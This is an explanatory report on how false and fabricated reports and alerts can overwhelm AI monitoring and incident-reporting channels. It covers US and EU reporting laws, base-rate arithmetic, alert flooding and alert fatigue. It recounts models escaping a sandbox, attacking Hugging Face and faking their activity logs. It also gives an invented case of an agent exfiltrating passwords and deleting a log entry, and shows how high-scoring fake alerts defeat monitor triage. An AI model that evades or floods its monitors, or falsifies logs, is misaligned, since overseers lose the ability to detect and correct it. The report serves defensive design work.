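# False and Fabricated Reports as a Threat to AI Monitoring and Incident Reporting

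## Which channels carry warnings about AI systems, and how can false reports harm them?

Developers, companies and governments use AI monitoring and incident reporting to learn when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Monitoring software checks many systems as they run and raises a warning when it detects a possible problem. Users, security researchers and employees also send warnings, and in a growing number of places the law requires developers to report to the government. These channels only work if someone reads the warnings and identifies the genuine ones. When too many false reports arrive, or a few conspicuous ones deceive the people who handle them, a genuine warning can go unanswered.

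The problem became more pressing in 2026. In dozens of recent incidents, AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's press release of November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. Governments have responded by asking for more reports, so there are more to check.

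A channel is any route that a warning about an AI system takes to reach someone who can act on it. A monitor is software, often an AI model, that watches an AI system. An alert is a warning that a monitor raises automatically, and a report is a warning that a person, an organisation or an AI system submits.

### From event to action

In an invented case, a hospital group uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to maintain its staff rosters. The agent comes across a file of passwords, copies it to a server outside the hospital and deletes the log entry that recorded the transfer.

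A monitor at the model's developer reads the agent's steps and raises an alert at ten past three. In the morning, a hospital technician notices odd network traffic and reports it through the developer's web form. The alert and the report concern the same event, but they sit in separate queues and nobody has connected them yet.

The next step is triage, the initial sorting that decides what gets checked and in what order. Suppose 400 alerts came in overnight and the staff on duty can properly check 40 a day. That limit is their review capacity, and a flood is when more alerts or reports come in than reviewers can check. Someone, or more likely a program, ranks the alerts by details visible in the alerts themselves, such as the monitor's score, the customer's name and the type of action. If the alert about the deleted log line ranks 25th, a person reads it that day, but if it ranks 90th, it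 waits.

Checking the warning takes most of the work. A reviewer reads the full record of the agent's steps, asks the hospital whether anyone authorised the transfer, and compares the hospital's own network records with the log that the agent altered. A harmless transfer, such as a scheduled backup, may look much the same from outside. No one acts until the check is done. Then the developer suspends the agent, the hospital changes its passwords, and the developer's lawyers work out whether they must inform the state.

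In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face spotted and stopped the attack without outside help, and that OpenAI did not trace it to its own test until some days later.

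### Five kinds of channel

Automated monitors can produce far more warnings than any other channel because they can examine every step an agent takes. OpenAI, for example, runs monitoring meant to catch misalignment, the pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. The alerts normally go to the company that runs the system, so outsiders seldom learn how many there are or how many prove wrong.

Developers can also give an AI system a way to report problems in its own work or in another agent's conduct. But the system making the report may be part of the problem. In the Hugging Face affair, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to an investigation by the nonprofit METR that the San Francisco news site Mission Local describes. A reviewer therefore cannot treat an AI system's account of events, or a log it could edit, as independent evidence.

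Users and outside researchers form a third, scattered channel. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite a European Commission poll on faulty consumer products. Of the consumers who had a problem, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If people treat AI products the same way, most of their reports will go to whichever company runs the app. Not every model developer has a form for such reports, and Wei and Heim found that the existing forms do not always capture what harm occurred. Security researchers can use bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database take submissions of alleged incidents from the public, filter them and publish the result. The OECD's AI Incident Monitor instead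 crawls the web for media reports and classifies them, so a false story in the press could enter a collection of that sort without anyone submitting it.

Whistleblowers report from inside the company. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes California's rules for them. The state protects any employee from retaliation for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief the board every quarter. Contractors have no such protection, although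 AI companies often hire them for safety testing.

Employees can use the internal channel if they believe their information in good faith, but they need reasonable cause for that belief to be protected against retaliation. Neither standard requires the warning to be true, so an employee who is honestly and reasonably mistaken is still protected. An employee who knowingly invents a danger meets neither standard.

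### Reports required by law

The fifth channel is the newest. In the conference version of their study, Wei and Heim (2026) counted only four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since adopted such mandates.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In late January LawAI knew of two, OpenAI and xAI. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. The term covers four situations:

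- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them out without authority, and death, injury or loss of property follows.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury follows.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

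A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur without harm. It would arguably cover a model that deliberately fed its monitor false alerts, if the catastrophic risk rose enough.

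The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. They can amend a report as they learn more.

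Members of the public can use the same state portal, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites both groups to submit in confidence. Cal OES "shall" review what developers send, but it "may" review what the public sends. The agency can therefore lawfully set aside the public's reports, which helps it cope with a flood of submissions but means that a genuine warning from an outsider may go unread. The statute does not require a sender to attach evidence, such as a log or a reproducer (a script or set of steps that the recipient can use to make the reported fault happen), so a false report needs little more than a plausible paragraph.

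The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual anonymised and aggregated summary of incidents it has reviewed, so a mass of unopened public reports might not appear in it.

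No count of the reports received under SB 53 appears to be public, so for now nobody outside the agency can say whether the portal receives junk, genuine warnings or almost nothing. The first summary is not yet due, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page lists nothing on AI incidents for 2025 or 2026. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

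There is some reason to suspect the last. At the same hearing, a Cal OES official said that the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The governor's November recommendations, which are not yet law, would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Both changes would catch events that the present rules miss. They would also increase the harm a false report could do, since more reports would need checking and a mistaken one could contribute to a shutdown order.

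The New York and Illinois laws resemble California's, which inspired them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). This deadline is shorter than California's, so the state gets warnings sooner, but there is less time to establish whether the warnings are right. The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Auditors could in principle compare a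 company's reports with its records.

European rules require much more information in each report. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, companies report serious incidents to national regulators, including violations of rights as well as threats to safety. Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a Code of Practice that accompanies the Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must give the authorities a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective steps and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the matter's resolution. Signatories must also give users, other companies and third parties a clear way to report incidents to the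 developer. Under the Code, developers therefore screen outsiders' reports first, whereas in California outsiders can report directly to the state.

California has not yet settled how it will do its own sorting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape the state's handling of AI risk for years. LawAI adds that Cal OES needs access to experts who can evaluate what it receives, and that it lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

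### Design choices that expose a channel

Other industries have run reporting systems for decades, and Wei and Heim looked to them for guidance. They reviewed nine: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then described each system along seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, either learning from incidents or holding someone accountable
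- who submits and who receives reports
- the type of incident (safety, rights or security)
- how far the risk has materialised, from a mere hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter is named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does afterwards

The study draws its comparisons from existing literature and does not measure what happens when a regulator changes one of these settings. It focuses more on overload and reliability than on deliberate fabrication, but it is still a good guide to where a channel is vulnerable to junk reports.

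The reporting threshold probably matters most. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low could inundate the system with reports of doubtful value. But much of what is worth learning involves no actual harm. They cite one estimate that near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, occur up to 300 times as often as harmful ones. If AI followed that pattern, a channel that received ten reports of harm a year could receive as many as 3,000 of near misses. Accepting reports of mere flaws would add still more, and Wei and Heim caution that these can overwhelm a system if most of them are product complaints. A vague threshold can instead lead to too little reporting. When American rules left it unclear which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, the manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety.

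Fear of exposure and reprisal is a main reason people stay silent, so allowing anonymous reports brings in warnings that would otherwise never arrive. But anonymous reports may be less reliable, and the recipient may have no way to ask follow-up questions. In the hospital case, a reviewer with no way to reply could not ask the technician for the network records. Confidential reporting, where the recipient knows the sender's name but keeps it from others, allows such questions.

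Accepting reports from more kinds of people increases the volume, but it can also make checking easier, because reviewers can compare accounts of the same event from different vantage points. In a US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that had already come from other sources. Some international systems also spread the work by having national bodies filter reports and pass on only those of general interest.

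A reporting channel can receive many reports and still be useful. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million since 1975, and Wei and Heim treat it as the model of a voluntary system. NASA runs it, removes identities and has no power to punish airlines, while the regulator mostly cannot use the reports in enforcement. The pilots and controllers who write the reports also know aviation, whereas reports to an AI portal open to everybody may come from people who don't know the field.

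By these criteria, the public side of California's portal is more exposed to false reports than the developers' side. Only a few companies must report, and the state knows who they are and can hold them to account. Anyone can write in on the public side with almost no effort, and only the agency's discretion limits how much reviewer time a report takes.

### What false reports do to a channel

Three more messages might reach the developer on the morning of the technician's report. A stranger describes an attack by an agent that does not exist and includes an invented log extract. A nurse who saw the nightly backup running reports it as a theft of patient data. A doctor complains that the assistant booked the wrong meeting room.

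The stranger's message is a fabricated report because its maker knows that the event did not happen as described. The nurse's is mistaken. Both are low-quality reports, a term for any report that is wrong or unsupported, whatever its sender believed. The doctor's complaint is true but trivial, and it still takes up a place in the queue. It may take a minute to dismiss, while the nurse's report could take an hour. The fabricated one may well take longest, because someone who wants to be believed supplies detail, and the reviewer has to check each item before concluding that nothing happened.

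One way false reports can do harm is by delaying the review of real ones. The technician's warning sits in the queue behind the others, and by the time a reviewer opens it, somebody has used the passwords. Nobody doubted the warning, but the reviewers had too many reports to reach it in time.

Loss of reputation instead makes people trust a channel less. The reviewer opens the technician's report but only glances at it, because the last fifty were worthless. The channel's precision, the share of its alerts or reports that prove genuine, has fallen, and the reviewer has adjusted to it. Senders can lose faith too. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates US railroads, set up a confidential reporting system on the aviation model, but only 23 of some 800 companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim do not blame false reports for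 that failure, but it shows that a channel can stay open and still receive few reports.

The operators may also close the channel or restrict it so severely that it is effectively closed, which stops genuine reports along with the junk. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, did this with their bug bounty after a run of AI-generated reports.

These harms can follow one another, but each can also happen alone. A flood of false reports can bury a real warning over a single weekend, before anyone trusts the channel less. A few fakes that fool a newspaper could ruin a channel's reputation even when few reports are waiting for review.

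All of this can happen without an adversary. A report takes up a reviewer's time whether the sender lied, misunderstood or was right about something unimportant. Reporting rules can add to the load. If a company can be penalized for failing to report but not for reporting too much, its lawyers will tend to send in the doubtful cases. A badly tuned monitor can also raise thousands of alerts a night.

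Intent also affects the timing and content of false reports, and how well punishment can prevent them. Someone who wants a particular warning to go unheard can choose when to send false ones and what they resemble, whereas honest errors arrive regardless of what else is in the queue. A penalty for false reports may deter a fabricator, but it has no effect on the monitor and may discourage the technician, who was unsure what the odd traffic meant, from reporting.

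## How many false reports does it take to bury a genuine one?

AI monitors mostly look for very rare events, so even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alerts than true ones. Reviewers may therefore miss genuine cases even when nobody is fabricating alerts. The number of fabricated alerts needed to make this much worse depends mainly on how many alerts reviewers can check and how well they can prioritize them beforehand.

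### Precision on an ordinary day

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000,000 sessions a day, where a session is one conversation with an AI system or one task that an agent carries out. Ten of the sessions are harmful, so the base rate, or the share of sessions that are harmful, is 1 in 100,000. The monitor raises an alert on 90% of harmful sessions (its detection rate) and on 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate).

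The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. The reviewers get 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are genuine, so precision is 9 divided by 1,009, or about 0.9%. Writing b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that produce a true alert, and the denominator is the share that produce any alert. When harm is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so f must be as small as b × d for half the alerts to be genuine. This monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, less than a hundredth of its actual rate.

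People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases intuitively, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this idea to software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive outnumber the sick.

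Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of its alarms are true. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect, reducing the share of true alarms from 66% to 58% at the lower false alarm rate. Axelsson concludes that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms. Of the detectors with published test results at the time, several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this example, though a few came close to the required rate.

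The same holds for the AI monitor. If it caught all ten harmful sessions, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. If it kept its current detection rate but made a tenth as many false alerts, it would produce 109 alerts a day with a precision of about 8%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper on the same problem, notes that acting on every signal is expensive while ignoring them makes the system useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

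Benchmark results give little idea of precision in real use. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built a set of about 6,200 agent transcripts, and the agent does something harmful in about half of them. A monitor with 90% detection and a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of over 99% on such a set, against 0.9% in the example. They therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, which they cap at 10%. That cap is high for a large service, where 10% of a million harmless sessions would be 100,000 false alerts a day. Pramod and colleagues also note that in practice operators set the tolerable false positive rate by how many alerts their staff can review. A team that can review 500 alerts out of a million sessions can tolerate a rate of about 0.05%.

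### Adding fabricated alerts

Suppose the team can review 500 alerts a day and picks them at random. It checks about half of the 1,009 alerts and finds, on average, about 4.5 of the 9 genuine cases. Then someone runs 4,000 harmless sessions made to look harmful, and the monitor flags them all. This adds only 0.4% to the day's traffic but raises the number of alerts to 5,009, so with the same 500 reviews the team finds, on average, about 0.9 genuine cases.

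| Fabricated alerts | Total alerts | Precision | Genuine cases found in 500 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,009 | 0.9% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,009 | 0.4% | 2.2 |
| 4,000 | 5,009 | 0.2% | 0.9 |
| 40,000 | 41,009 | 0.02% | 0.1 |

These figures are averages. The chance that the team misses all nine cases is about 0.2% on a normal day and about 39% during the flood.

If reviewers take alerts in random order, a genuine alert's chance of review is the review capacity divided by the number of alerts. That chance falls to one in ten when the total reaches ten times capacity, which is 5,000 alerts for this team but only 100 reports for an office that can check ten a week. A small channel is therefore much easier to flood than a large monitoring operation, even if the small channel normally keeps up with its reports. The first fabricated alerts also do the most damage. The first 1,000 cause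 the team to miss more than two genuine cases a day, and the next 3,000 together add about 1.3 to that.

A better monitor offers little protection against fabricated alerts. With a tenth of the false positives, the team could read all 109 alerts on a normal day and would find all nine cases. With 4,000 fabricated alerts added, it would find about 1.1, compared with 0.9 with the worse monitor. The improvement is small because almost all the alerts in the queue are now fabricated, so reducing the monitor's own false positives barely shortens the queue.

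A team with little spare capacity recovers slowly from a flood of alerts. If the team could review 1,200 alerts a day, it could handle the usual 1,009 and 191 more. If 4,000 extra alerts arrived in one day, they would leave a backlog of about 3,800, which would take 20 more days to clear. If the reviewers worked in order of arrival, a genuine alert that came in just after the flood would wait about three days.

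The same arithmetic applies to reports that people write. If the number of genuine reports stays the same, precision falls from 15% to 5% when the total triples. For example, if 15 of 100 reports are genuine, adding 200 bad ones leaves 15 genuine reports in 300. Those 200 extra reports can make it look as though the quality of what people send has collapsed.

The curl project's bug bounty started from about that level. In *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024, daniel.haxx.se), Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead, wrote that 73 of 477 reports, or 15.4%, had proved to be real vulnerabilities. If there had been three times as many reports, 1,431, and the same 73 real vulnerabilities, the share would have been 5.1%. Precision can also recover while the workload keeps growing. In 2026 Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that 15–16% of reports were again genuine vulnerabilities, but that reports were arriving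 at about double the 2025 rate.

### When ranking helps

Few teams would review alerts in random order. Most monitors give each session a suspicion score, and reviewers can start with the highest. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 honest false alerts score as high as the nine genuine ones and the other 900 score lower. The team then reads the top 109 alerts first, finds all nine genuine cases and has 391 reviews left.

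Fabricated alerts with low scores don't harm this team, however many there are, because a fabricated alert can displace a genuine one from review only if it scores at least as high. The table assumes that there are 4,000 fabricated alerts and that alerts with equal scores are reviewed in random order.

| Share of fabricated alerts that score as high as genuine ones | Alerts in the top group | Genuine cases found in 500 reviews |
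| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 109 | 9 |
| 10% | 509 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 2,109 | 2.1 |
| All | 4,109 | 1.1 |

Ranking therefore works well against crude fakes and honest errors, but almost stops working once most of the fakes score about as high as genuine alerts. If the fakes score higher, ranking does worse than random order. In that case, 500 fakes would take up every review and the team would find no genuine cases, while reviewing the same alerts in random order would still find about three.

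Even without such fakes, monitors vary a lot in how well they rank transcripts. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups and measured each by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Some of the attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. On these attacks, monitors that scored the agent's own actions reached an AUC of 0.99, but monitors that scored the content of the conversation reached only 0.52. Reviewers who sorted injection alerts by the conversation scores would in effect be reading them in random order.

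Even 0.99 may not be enough when harm is rare. If it held in live traffic, on average 1% of the million harmless sessions, or 10,000, would score higher than a harmful one. Some harmful sessions rank very low and raise that average, so clear-cut cases could still come near the top, but a team that can review only 500 sessions could easily miss the others.

Another problem is that harmless and harmful sessions can tie for the highest score. The monitors in the study score sessions from 1 to 10, and one design that Pramod and colleagues tried gave a 10 to about a quarter of the harmless transcripts in one part of the benchmark. No threshold could bring its false positive rate below about 25% on that part, and sorting by score would not separate those transcripts from harmful ones that also scored 10.

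The monitor's score is also the obvious way to find alerts to dismiss. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes how false alarms overlap with other alerts when reviewers sort by that score. It proposes training a second program on sessions that the monitor confidently judged safe, then using it to pick out false alarms that resemble them, but cautions that those sessions may not be representative of the false alarms. This problem is probably worse for fabricated alerts, since someone who wants to trigger the monitor has good reason to make them look unlike safe sessions. Reviewers would then need evidence from outside the monitor, or a way to group similar alerts so that one check settles many.

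### What it costs to refute a report

This section has so far assumed that every review takes the same amount of work. In practice, someone who invents a report can name any fault anywhere in a system. The recipient then has to find the relevant part, work out whether the fault could occur there, and often try to reproduce it. Failing to reproduce the fault does not rule it out, because the recipient may have tried the wrong way.

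In 2025, Stenberg roughly estimated on daniel.haxx.se that each report to curl occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for as long as three hours. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. In the period that Stenberg reviewed in 2024, curl received about six reports a month, which would take 9 to 72 hours at those rates. If the number of reports tripled without any more genuine ones, as in the fall from 15% to 5% precision, the work would rise to between 27 and 216 hours a month.

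No published study seems to have measured the effort of making a false report, so nobody can confidently give the ratio between that effort and the effort of checking one. Checking probably takes much more, since a language model can write a plausible report in seconds. But reports that stand up to checking take more work to make, and the recipient can throw out a hundred copies of the same story after refuting one. Asking for a reproducer also shifts some of the work back to the sender. The threat of a flood therefore depends on how much effort it takes to make a fake that the recipient cannot dismiss at a glance.

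When both sides have enough skill, cost can also decide which one wins. The defender's cost for each fabricated report is roughly proportional to the time it takes to refute. If AI tools cut that time from an hour to a minute, the same staff could check sixty times as many reports, and a flood would have to be sixty times larger to have the same effect. Tools that make reports cheaper to fabricate help the attacker instead. Forecasting which effect will be larger would require figures for both sides' costs, and at present there are only scattered figures for one of them.

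### Ignoring alerts on purpose

The examples so far assume that a reviewer who opens an alert always judges it correctly. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu, 2021) drops that assumption. An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a computer so many requests that it cannot serve its real users. In an informational one, the attacker uses up people's attention by triggering many alerts with feints, which are attacks meant only to distract, and hides the real attack among them.

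In Huang and Zhu's model, feints and real attacks arrive one after another at random intervals, and each triggers an alert. The alert has a label, such as the part of the system it concerns, but the operator can't tell from it whether the attack is real. A single operator inspects one alert at a time and decides that it is a feint, that it is real, or that the answer is unclear. The operator's accuracy rises in steps as inspection time increases. The simulations use a single step, so an operator who spends less than a certain time on an alert never reaches a correct decision, while one who spends longer recognises every feint and 90% of real attacks.

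Without help, the operator drops the current alert whenever a new one appears. The chance of having enough time to judge an alert is then e^(−x), where x is the average number of new alerts that arrive in the time it takes to judge one. The operator has enough time for 37% of alerts if x is 1, but only 5% if x is 3, despite being busy the whole time.

Huang and Zhu then let software highlight only every second, third or later alert and make the rest inconspicuous. The operator never looks at the muted alerts, so has longer for each of the others. When x is 3, highlighting every fifth alert gives the operator enough time for about 82% of the highlighted alerts. That is 16% of all alerts, three times as many as the operator could judge by trying to look at everything. Muting does harm when alerts are less frequent. When x is 0.5, highlighting only every second alert reduces the share of all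 alerts that the operator has enough time for from 61% to 45%.

Whether muting is worthwhile also depends on how harmful it is to leave an alert undecided. Huang and Zhu assign a reward to correct decisions and a penalty to wrong and undecided ones, and define risk as the total penalty over time. When the penalty for an undecided alert is about as large as the reward for a correct decision, muting more alerts lowers the risk up to a point, then raises it because too many go unread. They call this U-shaped relationship the "law of rational risk-reduction inattention". But when the penalty is much larger than the reward, each additional muted alert raises the risk in their simulation, and the operator does best to look at as many alerts as possible.

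The second case may seem closer to AI monitoring, where one missed alert could be a catastrophe. But the model adds up costs per inspection, not per hour, so a longer inspection, during which more alerts go by, has a higher cost even if the operator settles more alerts in a day. When x is 3, muting leaves fewer alerts undecided overall, so on an hourly count it would be the better choice even if each undecided alert had a very high cost. The argument for deliberate inattention in a heavy flood of alerts is somewhat stronger than Huang and Zhu's results indicate.

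These results come from formulas and simulations, and no human operators took part. The model assumes that a new alert always interrupts the operator, that judgement improves in sudden steps, and that extra time never makes it worse. A real reviewer might finish one alert before turning to the next, or see at a glance that two alerts are the same. The software also chooses which alerts to mute by their place in the sequence, regardless of content, so it is as likely to mute a real attack as a feint.

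In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) gave the follow-up model a more detailed operator, who has a level of expertise and becomes less efficient when too many alerts arrive during an inspection. They based this pattern on the Yerkes–Dodson law, a finding in psychology that moderate stress improves performance and high stress impairs it. The operator may also be reluctant to abandon an alert after spending a long time on it, a form of the sunk cost fallacy. The RADAMS program learns by trial and error how many of the following alerts to mute, depending on the label of the one under inspection.

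Huang and Zhu proved that when operators try to inspect every alert, risk grows with the arrival rate multiplied by the time each alert takes to judge. Doubling the number of alerts therefore raises risk as much as doubling the time each one takes, so an attacker could do as much harm with fewer but more confusing feints. In a simulated control room, the best strategy was to mute the next three alerts every time, which reduced risk by up to 20%. Inspections in the simulation took seconds, such as 20 seconds for a real attack of high importance. Checking an AI incident against outside records takes far longer, so reports could arrive much less often and have the same effect.

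Once feints made up more than 80% of arrivals, the operator did no better with RADAMS than without it. In the example of the million sessions, fabricated alerts make up about 80% of the total after the flood, and the monitor's ordinary errors make up nearly all the rest. Huang and Zhu gave the attacker a fixed budget and assumed that a real attack cost 4 cents, that a feint cost a tenth of that, and that an unresolved alert cost the defender $300. When they raised the cost of a feint to half that of a real attack, the attacker could afford fewer feints, and a flood made up mostly of feints posed less risk.

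## What happens to people who review mostly false alerts?

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention and response among people who see too many alerts, most of them false. The term covers three effects with different causes. Reviewers may have too little time for each alert, so they dismiss a genuine one that they would have recognised with more time. They may have enough time but distrust the alerts because most have been false. Or they may search carefully and still miss a genuine case because such cases are rare. Psychologists call this third effect the prevalence effect.

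Hiring more reviewers relieves a shortage of time but does little if all of them distrust the alarm. Fabricated alerts take up reviewers' time and lower the share of genuine cases in the queue as soon as they arrive, but reviewers can learn from them to distrust the alarm only after finding out that they were false.

Much of the evidence comes from security operations centres, teams that watch an organisation's networks for break-ins. Most of the rest comes from studies of doctors, radiologists and people who live with tornado warnings.

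### How many alerts go unread

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, has surveyed security operations centres every year for a decade. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 practitioners and 69 senior executives. Practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, though only 14% chose it. The survey does not report how many alerts the centres receive or leave uninvestigated.

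SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which a software vendor sponsored, states that two-thirds of teams cannot keep up and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. It credits both figures to the institute's 2025 survey, but neither appears in the published report of that survey, Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*. The figures may come from unpublished answers, but readers cannot check them.

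According to the same SANS paper, an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each alert. The most common size for a centre is about ten people, according to Crowley's 2025 report. If all ten spent an eight-hour day on nothing but alerts, they could review 480 at that rate.

Companies that sell AI tools for this work do publish rates from surveys. *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (TechSpective, 2026) describes a survey that the vendor Crogl commissioned from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) describes another by the vendor Prophet Security, which gives its own account in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026).

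Peer-reviewed figures come from two studies. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven centres for *99% False Positives*. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts from the security team of an American supercomputing centre.

| Source | Basis | Alerts a day | Outcome |
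| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TechSpective | Survey for Crogl | 4,330 on average | 63% not investigated |
| Expert Insights and Kohgadai | Prophet's survey of 250 security professionals | About 100 at the median organisation | 28% not investigated |
| Alahmadi and colleagues | Survey of 20 practitioners | Under 5,000 for 45% of them, over 100,000 for some | Genuine: 1% in one person's estimate, 25% in another's |
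| Yang and colleagues | Logs of one nine-person team, 2018–2022 | 24,000 to 134,000 | 0.01% tied to successful attacks |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of average, because a few very large organisations can pull a mean into the thousands while the median stays near 100. The surveys also do not define what counts as investigating an alert. In the Crogl survey, seven people investigate 37% of 4,330 daily alerts, or about 229 each. That leaves roughly two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day, which is enough to glance at it but seldom enough to check it against other records.

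Alert totals also depend on how alerts are counted. At the supercomputing centre, a single intrusion in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all from one burst of login attempts. A team that groups such alerts before review would count one. Since 2020 the centre has also had equipment that acts on some alerts automatically, so its nine staff did not have to handle every alert themselves. Yang and colleagues caution that one research network, much of it deliberately open to outsiders, may not resemble a company's.

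### What reviewers mean by a false alert

In security work, "false positive rate" often means the share of alerts that are false, but in the million-session calculation it meant the share of harmless events that raise an alert. A monitor that raises alerts on only 0.1% of harmless events can easily produce alerts that are false 99% of the time.

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." When the researchers asked others what they meant by a false positive, many described alerts that were technically correct, which one interviewee called benign triggers. The software had found what its rule described, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. One customer sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command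 that attackers use. The team could not switch the rule off because a real attack would match it too.

In Yang and colleagues' logs, benign triggers made up 49% of alerts, and at least another 27% came from real attacks that failed. So most of the alerts that led nowhere were responses to something real. This helps to explain why interviewees in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) complained about the volume of alerts but did not regard false positives as a major problem.

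Better software can remove wrong alerts from a team's queue, but someone still has to supply the missing context for a benign trigger, such as the hospital's scheduled backup.

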